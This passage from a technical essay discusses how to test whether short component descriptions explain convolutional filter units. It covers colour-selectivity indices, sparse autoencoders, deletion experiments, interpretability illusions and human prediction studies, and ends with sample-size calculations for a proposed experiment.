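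In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) went on to study how the weights produce this behaviour. They built a replacement network by hand from the main ideas they had found, and its artificial curve units approximate the real ones across a range of radii and orientations. The artificial units are less robust to changes in colour and texture, so the explanation accounts for the geometry of curve detection better than for this robustness.

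Writing a replacement filter by hand would also be a good test of a component description. Truncating a kernel copies its exact low-order coefficients, which can number more than a thousand for a deep filter, so it doesn't test a short description. A researcher could instead write a filter using only the stated edge direction, strength and colour contrast, then compare its tuning curves with the original's. If the curves differ, the short description omits something that affects the response.

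### Measuring colour selectivity from photographs

Colour tuning can also be measured from the photographs that activate a unit most. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, did this for VGG-M, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers. For each unit, they averaged up to 100 image crops that produced at least 70% of its maximum activation, giving more weight to those that activated it more strongly. They found the main axis along which colours vary in the average image and measured its angle from the grey axis. Dividing this angle by 90° gives an index from 0 for grey to 1 for pure colour.

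By this measure, 40% of first-layer units are colour selective, compared with 30% in the second layer and around 20% in deeper ones. When Rafegas and colleagues converted the test images to greyscale, the network's error rate rose from 27.5% to 51.1%. Part of this increase may come from the greyscale images being unfamiliar, since the network had trained on colour photographs.

The index provides an independent check on the colour reading. First-layer filters with a large share of energy in their colour remainders should score high. The index still applies in deeper layers, but the components there do not directly predict anything about hue.

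The index can miss some kinds of colour selectivity. If a unit responds equally to yellow and blue, its average image will tend towards grey and its index will be low. Harris and colleagues raise a related objection to a 2018 study by Rafegas and Vanrell, which described units that respond to two opposite hues as opponent. Such a unit might simply respond to both colours, and only testing which colours inhibit it can show whether it is opponent. The components predict that, at constant average brightness, a linear filter that responds more to yellow than to grey will respond less to blue than to grey. If a unit responds more to both colours than to grey, the cause must be a nonlinear step, such as ReLU in an earlier layer, and no single colour contrast describes the unit's response.

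### Units that mix several features

A tuning test can fail because the unit mixes several features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* gives an example from the second layer, unit 44 of conv2d1, which Olah and collaborators had been unable to categorise. A sparse autoencoder splits it into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. The component reading is meant to identify brightness gradients and colour contrast, but a single preferred angle and hue would summarise this unit badly.

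The same paper describes a unit in mixed3b that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder splits it mainly into two ordinary single-curve features and one double-curve feature that still responds to both orientations. When the researcher retrained the autoencoder with a stronger penalty on active features, the double-curve feature's maximum activation fell and the two single-curve features became stronger. This suggests the double-curve feature was at least partly a failure of the original autoencoder.

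An analyst can use components and sparse autoencoders together in the first layer. Before ReLU, any weighted combination of first-layer filters is itself a filter, so it also splits into DC, gradient and higher-order components. If the components predicted edge angle more accurately for the combinations an autoencoder found than for individual units, mixing would be a likely reason for the errors in the predictions for individual units.

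In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) trained autoencoders on later layers of InceptionV1, allowing exactly 32 active features at a time. Each of these layers has parallel branches with different kernel sizes. In mixed4d, the colour features that Bozoukov identified mostly rely on units in a 1×1 branch, while features for animal parts rely more on the 5×5 branch. These are selected examples, but if the pattern is general, an analysis of only the larger kernels would miss much of how the layer handles colour.

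Autoencoder features aren't necessarily the network's natural units either. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that a standard sparse autoencoder breaks a continuous property into many separate features, each covering a narrow range. They trained a version in which one feature can have several dimensions. In InceptionV1, one of these features covers curves at every orientation. They describe the original curve units and the earlier autoencoder features as partial views of it.

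They also split the block's activity into waves by how many times each repeats as a curve makes a full turn. Waves that repeat once, twice and three times account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The same analysis of a first-layer tuning curve would be a stricter test than the preferred angle alone. Turning an edge by 180° about the centre of a kernel is the point inversion used earlier to define symmetry, so before bias and ReLU, an even kernel must give the same response after half a turn and an odd kernel must give the opposite response. Even kernels can therefore produce only waves that repeat an even number of times, and odd kernels only waves that repeat an odd number of times. If the measured curve contains both, a gradient alone can't account for it.

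### Deleting one component from one unit

Tuning curves show whether a prediction is correct. To test whether the component behind the prediction causes the response, an analyst can delete it from one unit, leave the rest of the network unchanged and measure the tuning curves again. If a gradient makes the unit prefer an edge direction, deleting it should remove that preference but keep the unit's hue preference. This test is far more specific than the truncation experiments, which changed every 3×3 kernel in a network at once.

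In the first layer, algebra guarantees part of the result, because a filter with zero DC remainder gives the same summed input for all uniform colours of equal average brightness. The outcome is less certain for sharp edges and for the output after ReLU.

The bias can make a deletion appear to remove more than it did. The kernel with rows of 0, 1, 2 responds with 810 to the edge patch from the start and 900 to a blank patch of brightness 100. With a bias of −500, the outputs are 310 and 400. Deleting the DC component reduces the responses to 270 and 0 before the bias is added, so the unit outputs 0 for both patches. The gradient component is unchanged, but its response to the edge is too small to overcome the bias by itself. An analyst who saw only the outputs could wrongly conclude that the DC component was detecting the edge.

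Replacing the DC contribution with its average solves this. The average over these two patches is 720, and adding it as a constant gives outputs of 490 for the edge and 220 for the blank patch. The unit now responds more to the edge than to the blank patch, as its gradient predicts.

Any deletion is likely to disturb a unit somewhat, so the result needs comparing with the deletion of something else of the same size. If the component has a share s of the energy of kernel k, a random deletion with equal energy is

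d = s × k + √(s(1 − s)) × ‖k‖ × n

where ‖k‖ is the kernel's norm and n is a random pattern of length 1 at right angles to k. This removes the kernel's projection onto a random direction, just as the original deletion removes its projection onto DC or the gradients. Repeating it with many random patterns shows how much the tuning curves change by chance.

Deleting components with equal energy can disrupt a unit's response by different amounts. In the example kernel with 10% DC and 10% gradient energy, deleting DC removes a signal with a variance of 10, and deleting the gradients removes one with a variance of 0.4. A random deletion of the same energy removes a signal with an average variance of about 1.2. Deleting DC would therefore look unusually damaging, and deleting the gradients unusually harmless, regardless of their roles in the unit. A second set of random deletions, matched by response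 variance instead of energy, would correct for this.

Researchers studying language models have also disagreed about what to delete. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that intervening on part of a model's activity can create "interpretability illusions", in which the result appears to confirm a false explanation. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion was broad enough to include reasonable explanations, and that the illusions found in practice came from how the experiments trained and evaluated the interventions. The disputed methods search for the part of the activity to change, whereas DCT patterns are fixed in advance, so an analyst can't accidentally tune them to give the desired effect. Deleting a pattern can still put a unit into a state that never occurs naturally.

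Even a successful deletion is evidence only about that unit. Deleting the gradient from one of 64 filters may not visibly change the classifier's outputs if other filters respond most strongly to similar edges. Testing whether the classifier relies on the response to those edges may therefore require deleting the gradient from all of these filters together.

### Familiar and unfamiliar images

A description can predict a unit's responses well on ordinary photographs but fail on other images. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in small language models in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. One task was to match closing brackets with the correct opening brackets. They simplified the trained model by keeping only the strongest directions in part of its internal activity, much as an analyst might keep only a few components of a kernel.

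With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect but the simplified model often gave different answers, so anyone relying on it would have underestimated how well the original generalised. Another simplification, which replaced a spread of attention with a single choice, did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training, and would therefore have led to an overestimate. That method didn't use data to select directions, so fixing a simplification in advance is not enough to prevent these errors.

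Friedman and colleagues saw a similar gap when they trained models on Java code and tested them on other programming languages. The largest gap came from one component that helped the model repeat words from earlier in the code. The simplified model agreed with the original on 75% of these predictions in Java and on as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. Friedman and colleagues suggest that some features are weak in the model's activity but essential for unfamiliar inputs, so a method that keeps only the strongest features loses them.

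These were language models, so the figures don't carry over to convolutional filters, but the variance formula shows how the same failure could occur there. In the example kernel, the low-order components explain 96% of the response variance on smooth photographs. They explain only 20% on images where all nine patterns vary equally, such as random noise, because the higher-order weights contribute much more to the variance. Woven fabric, line drawings and fine print would fall in between.

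Simple test images have the opposite weakness. Friedman and colleagues point out that early retina research used bars and grids, and that natural stimuli later revealed cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Tests with isolated bars could not have revealed this behavior. An analyst should therefore report the angular error for edges and gratings, and report R² separately for ordinary photographs, fine textures and drawings, because a single average could hide the type of image on which the prediction fails.

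## Testing whether people can use the description

Even if the components predict a unit's responses accurately, a person who reads them may not be able to make the same predictions. Researchers usually use a prediction task to test claims that something is "human-interpretable". A participant sees an explanation of a unit, then picks which of two new images activates the unit more. Random guessing is correct 50% of the time.

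### Experiments with example images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on units in the middle layers of the network InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, either photographs or synthetic images optimised for the unit. In the first experiment, ten participants judged 45 units and chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with synthetic images and close to 50% with no examples. The researchers had included photographs only as a simple baseline and did not expect them to work better.

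A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference in accuracy between people who knew about CNNs and people who didn't. The number of examples mattered more. Participants were 91% accurate when they saw nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating photographs, and 73% accurate when they saw a single strongly activating one.

These scores are close to a best case, because the two test photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's range. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder task. They took one photograph that activates a unit strongly and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to say which copy still activated the unit more, which requires knowing what in the photograph the unit responds to. Each of the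 five conditions had 50 crowd workers. Participants scored 60% without examples and 66% to 67% with them, whatever the type of example. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object uncovered gives 63%, so participants who saw examples did only slightly better than this simple rule.

The result may depend on which units are tested. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeated the covering task with 174 participants on the output units of VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer (which is not a CNN). This time the type of visualisation did affect the score. Each output unit stands for a named class, so a good picture of it may be easier to recognise.

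In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) reused the original task to find out whether larger models are easier to interpret. They tested 767 units from nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. Scores with photographs were about 80% for every model, and no newer model beat InceptionV1.

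For two of the models, they then used slightly less extreme test images, chosen at the 99th percentile of a unit's activation instead of at the very top. Scores dropped sharply, and scores with synthetic images fell almost to chance. Participants could recognise what activates a unit most strongly but had a limited understanding of its behaviour otherwise.

### Single units and directions

People may also find units hard to interpret because each one mixes several features. In *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), Julien Colin and collaborators compared single units with directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's units. For each unit, they used NMF to find ten directions in its layer, then kept the direction that was most often the strongest in the 300 images that activated the unit most. The results below come from a later revision, which analysed data from 392 participants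 in three experiments.

| Network and test | Single units | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

"Matched categories" means that the strong and weak examples showed similar kinds of objects. Without matching, a participant can solve some trials by noticing that all the weak examples show monkeys and rejecting the test image that shows one. The researchers considered their matching only partly successful.

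The scores for directions rose with depth, while those for single units showed no significant trend. VGG16 and ResNet50 are also the networks that Frija-Altarac and Toews decomposed, so 76% to 77% is a rough benchmark for what people can learn about these networks' units from photographs alone. If a component description does badly in a deep layer, the reason may be that the unit has no short summary.

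### Scoring above 50% without an explanation

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much participants gain from eliminating the wrong answer. They kept the weak examples but replaced the strong ones with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what activates it. Participants still scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, compared with 83% and 80% on the ordinary task in 2023. ResNet-50 therefore had the higher score on the ordinary task but the smaller gain over this baseline, 23 points against 26.

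Each experiment has to measure its own baseline, because people can score above chance without useful information. On ResNet-50, they score 60% with uninformative strong examples. A component description with the same score would be significantly better than guessing in a large enough sample, but no better than those examples.

Instead of having participants choose between two images, Colin and colleagues asked them to click where they thought a feature would appear in a new image, or to describe the feature in their own words. The analysis covered 377 participants and six vision transformers. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their success. They were most confident, on average, with DINOv2, but it came last on the clicking task and on how well people's descriptions agreed. Researchers therefore can't replace prediction tasks with asking people whether an explanation seems clear.

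Ratings have a similar weakness when participants already know the intended answer. *VITAL* (2025) tested a method for making synthetic images on 58 participants. In one task, they rated how well an image fitted a given word, and in another, they described an image without being given a word. The paper identifies the rating task as the most biased.

The choice of test images can also make a description look better than it is. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that checking a description only against the images that activate a unit most strongly measures recall, the share of those images that the description fits. Nearly every photograph contains an edge, so "contains an edge" would have excellent recall for almost any first-layer unit, but it would not help anyone tell which photographs activate the unit.

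### Automated substitutes

Testing people is expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reduced the estimated cost of comparing five description methods from $108,000 to $720, partly by showing raters the most informative images more often and correcting for this in the analysis. The best of the five methods, Linear Explanations, describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, as a component description does in a deep layer.

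Other methods don't rely on human participants. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, introduced a score that estimates how easily people could interpret a unit from example images. It correlates well with human results, but because it is based on example images, it can't assess a written description. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated synthetic images for 100 features, and the people and both models preferred the same method.

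An AI model could help choose between wordings of a component description before a human study. But if it received the coefficients, it would be a misleading substitute for a human reader, because it could calculate the unit's response from them. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that its computed measures often outperformed the human participants. This is an advantage in a measuring tool, but it means the scores don't estimate how well people understand a description.

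Automated scores also need the untrained control described earlier. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that some of these scores fail it.

### A test for component descriptions

The main experiments above explained units with images. Researchers could use the same task to test DC and gradient components, with a few changes.

For a first-layer unit, the components translate into a sentence, such as "bright above, dark below, tilted 30 degrees" or "more yellow than blue throughout". Fixed rules should generate the sentence, so that nobody improves the wording after seeing what the unit responds to. The sentence must include the DC component when it is large. For the kernel with rows of 0, 1, 2, a participant told only "vertical edge, brighter on the right" would wrongly choose an edge over a bright blank patch.

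The test images should be patches the size of the unit's receptive field, enlarged on the screen. In VGG16's first layer, these patches are three pixels by three. A standard input photograph contains about 50,000 of them, and nobody could judge by eye which of two photographs has more edges tilted at 30 degrees. Some pairs could consist of a patch and its mirror image, which have the same colours and contrast, so people would have to use the arrangement of the pixels to answer.

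Each participant would see one of the following.

| Explanation shown | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Component sentence | The description being tested |
| Picture of the low-order part | What the sentence loses by using words |
| Picture of the full kernels | What leaving out higher-order components loses |
| Nine strongly activating patches | How well people do without seeing weights |
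| Sentence from another unit in the same layer | How much any plausible sentence helps |
| Nothing | How well people do with simple rules |

The borrowed sentence is the most important control. If most first-layer units respond to strong contrast, participants given any sentence about edges will choose the patch with more contrast, and they will often be right.

For each pair, the researchers should also calculate which patch the low-order components favour. If the calculation is right for 80% of pairs and participants are right for 60%, the components contain information that people aren't getting from the sentence. If both are right for 60%, better wording is unlikely to help much.

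Descriptions of filters in deeper layers need to name the channels, as in "more fur on the left than on the right". Participants might succeed using the word "fur" alone, so another group should see only the channel names. Nobody can take in 512 kernels, so each picture could show just the ten with the most energy, with a note of how much of the filter's energy they contain.

Researchers should choose a layer at random and then a random unit within it, as Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel did. For a sample of 84 units from VGG16, this gives six or seven from each layer. A simple random sample would include only one or two from the first layer, which has 64 of the network's 4,224 convolutional units, while the last six layers have 73%. Zimmermann and colleagues left out the very first convolutional layers on the grounds that researchers can interpret those by inspecting the filters. A component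 description depends on that assumption, so this test should include the first layer and ideally cover all 64 of its units in a separate experiment.

Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between hand-picked and random units. Hand-picking is riskier here because researchers can look up which kernels have a large low-order share before choosing. With random units, they can plot scores against that share. If the components help people, scores should rise as the share increases.

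### How many trials

Suppose participants' true accuracy is 60% and the experiment has to distinguish this from a chance rate of 50%. The usual standard is an 80% probability of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of independent trials is

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

With p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.6, the bracket is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39. Its square, divided by 0.01, gives 194.

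That comparison is the easiest because it treats the 50% baseline as known, but the control with uninformative examples shows that it isn't. If the baseline comes from a second group of participants, who score 50%, each group needs 388 trials. Smaller differences need many more, and distinguishing 75% with the full kernels from 70% with the sentence takes about 1,250 trials per group. A smaller experiment that found no significant difference would not show that the sentence is as good as the kernels.

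Trials also aren't independent if they share a unit or a participant. An easy unit is easy for everyone, so the thirtieth response to it adds little. The required number grows by a factor of about

1 + (a − 1)ρᵤ + (b − 1)ρₚ

Here a is the number of responses per unit and b the number per participant. ρᵤ and ρₚ are the shares of the variance in answers that come from differences between units and between participants. If accuracy varies between units with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, ρᵤ is 0.15²/0.24, or about 0.09. If it varies between participants with a standard deviation of 5 points, ρₚ is about 0.01. With 40 trials per participant, the number of trials needed rises from 194 to about 350 if each unit gets five responses, and to about 800 if each gets 30.

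Testing more units is therefore better than testing each one more often. Colin and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a pilot study. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected 30 responses for each unit, but they wanted a reasonable estimate for every unit as well as an average.

Testing the claim would not cost much. The six groups in the table need 388 trials each. Multiplying the total by 1.78 to account for five responses per unit gives about 4,150 trials, or 104 participants doing 40 trials each. Paying them $2.79 each, as in the 2023 experiment, would cost about $290, before fees and replacements for people who fail the attention checks.

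### Whether a partly accurate description is enough

Suppose the one-sentence description raises people's accuracy from 55% to 70%. Some people would call it interpretable because it clearly helps, and every short description leaves something out. A complete list of weights is perfectly accurate, but most readers would learn nothing from it.

The objection is that the description's omissions may matter most where someone needs the explanation. The fall in scores at the 99th percentile shows how quickly an understanding based on a unit's clearest cases can fail on less clear ones. "Detects vertical edges" may be right for door frames but wrong for woven fabric, and an engineer is more likely to be investigating how the unit responds to the fabric.

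The component test should record participants' confidence as well as their accuracy. If participants are less confident on the trials they get wrong, they can use a partial description cautiously. In the 2023 experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues found that more confident answers were more often correct for almost all models when the examples were photographs, but for two models at most when they were synthetic images. A description that gives 70% accuracy and leaves participants less sure of their wrong answers could be more useful than one that gives 75% accuracy but leaves them equally confident throughout.

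Researchers could also test how the length of the description affects accuracy by comparing sentences that use one, two or four coefficients. This would show how much accuracy the extra coefficients add, and researchers would not have to set an arbitrary threshold for "interpretable".

### Whether prediction is the right standard

The best reason to use the prediction task is that an explanation can fail it. Without such a test, a researcher can look at a gradient kernel and a few photographs of edges and feel that the explanation fits them.

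But people can pass without understanding the unit, as the elimination results show. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when participants found the right image. People can also fail despite understanding the unit. Someone who knows how long multiplication works can't give the product of two six-digit numbers at a glance, and adding up the contributions of 512 kernels is no easier. If people fail the test, the description doesn't support quick predictions, but it could still be a correct account of the mechanism.

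The component test should include both experts and non-experts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) notes that explanations of single units are meant for people who build or analyse models, and it recruited 100 participants with experience of AI evaluation tasks. Expertise made no difference when the explanations were photographs, but it might when they are sentences about gradients and opposed channels.

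Some uses of an explanation don't involve predicting which image activates a filter more. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that their task can't show whether an explanation helps with other work, such as comparing networks. An engineer might use the components to compress a layer or write a replacement filter, and can judge them by whether that works. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys in ordinary language and tests the descriptions by generating images from them. A description of a filter could pass a similar test even if no participant could use it to choose between two photographs, but calling it "human-interpretable" would still require evidence from people.
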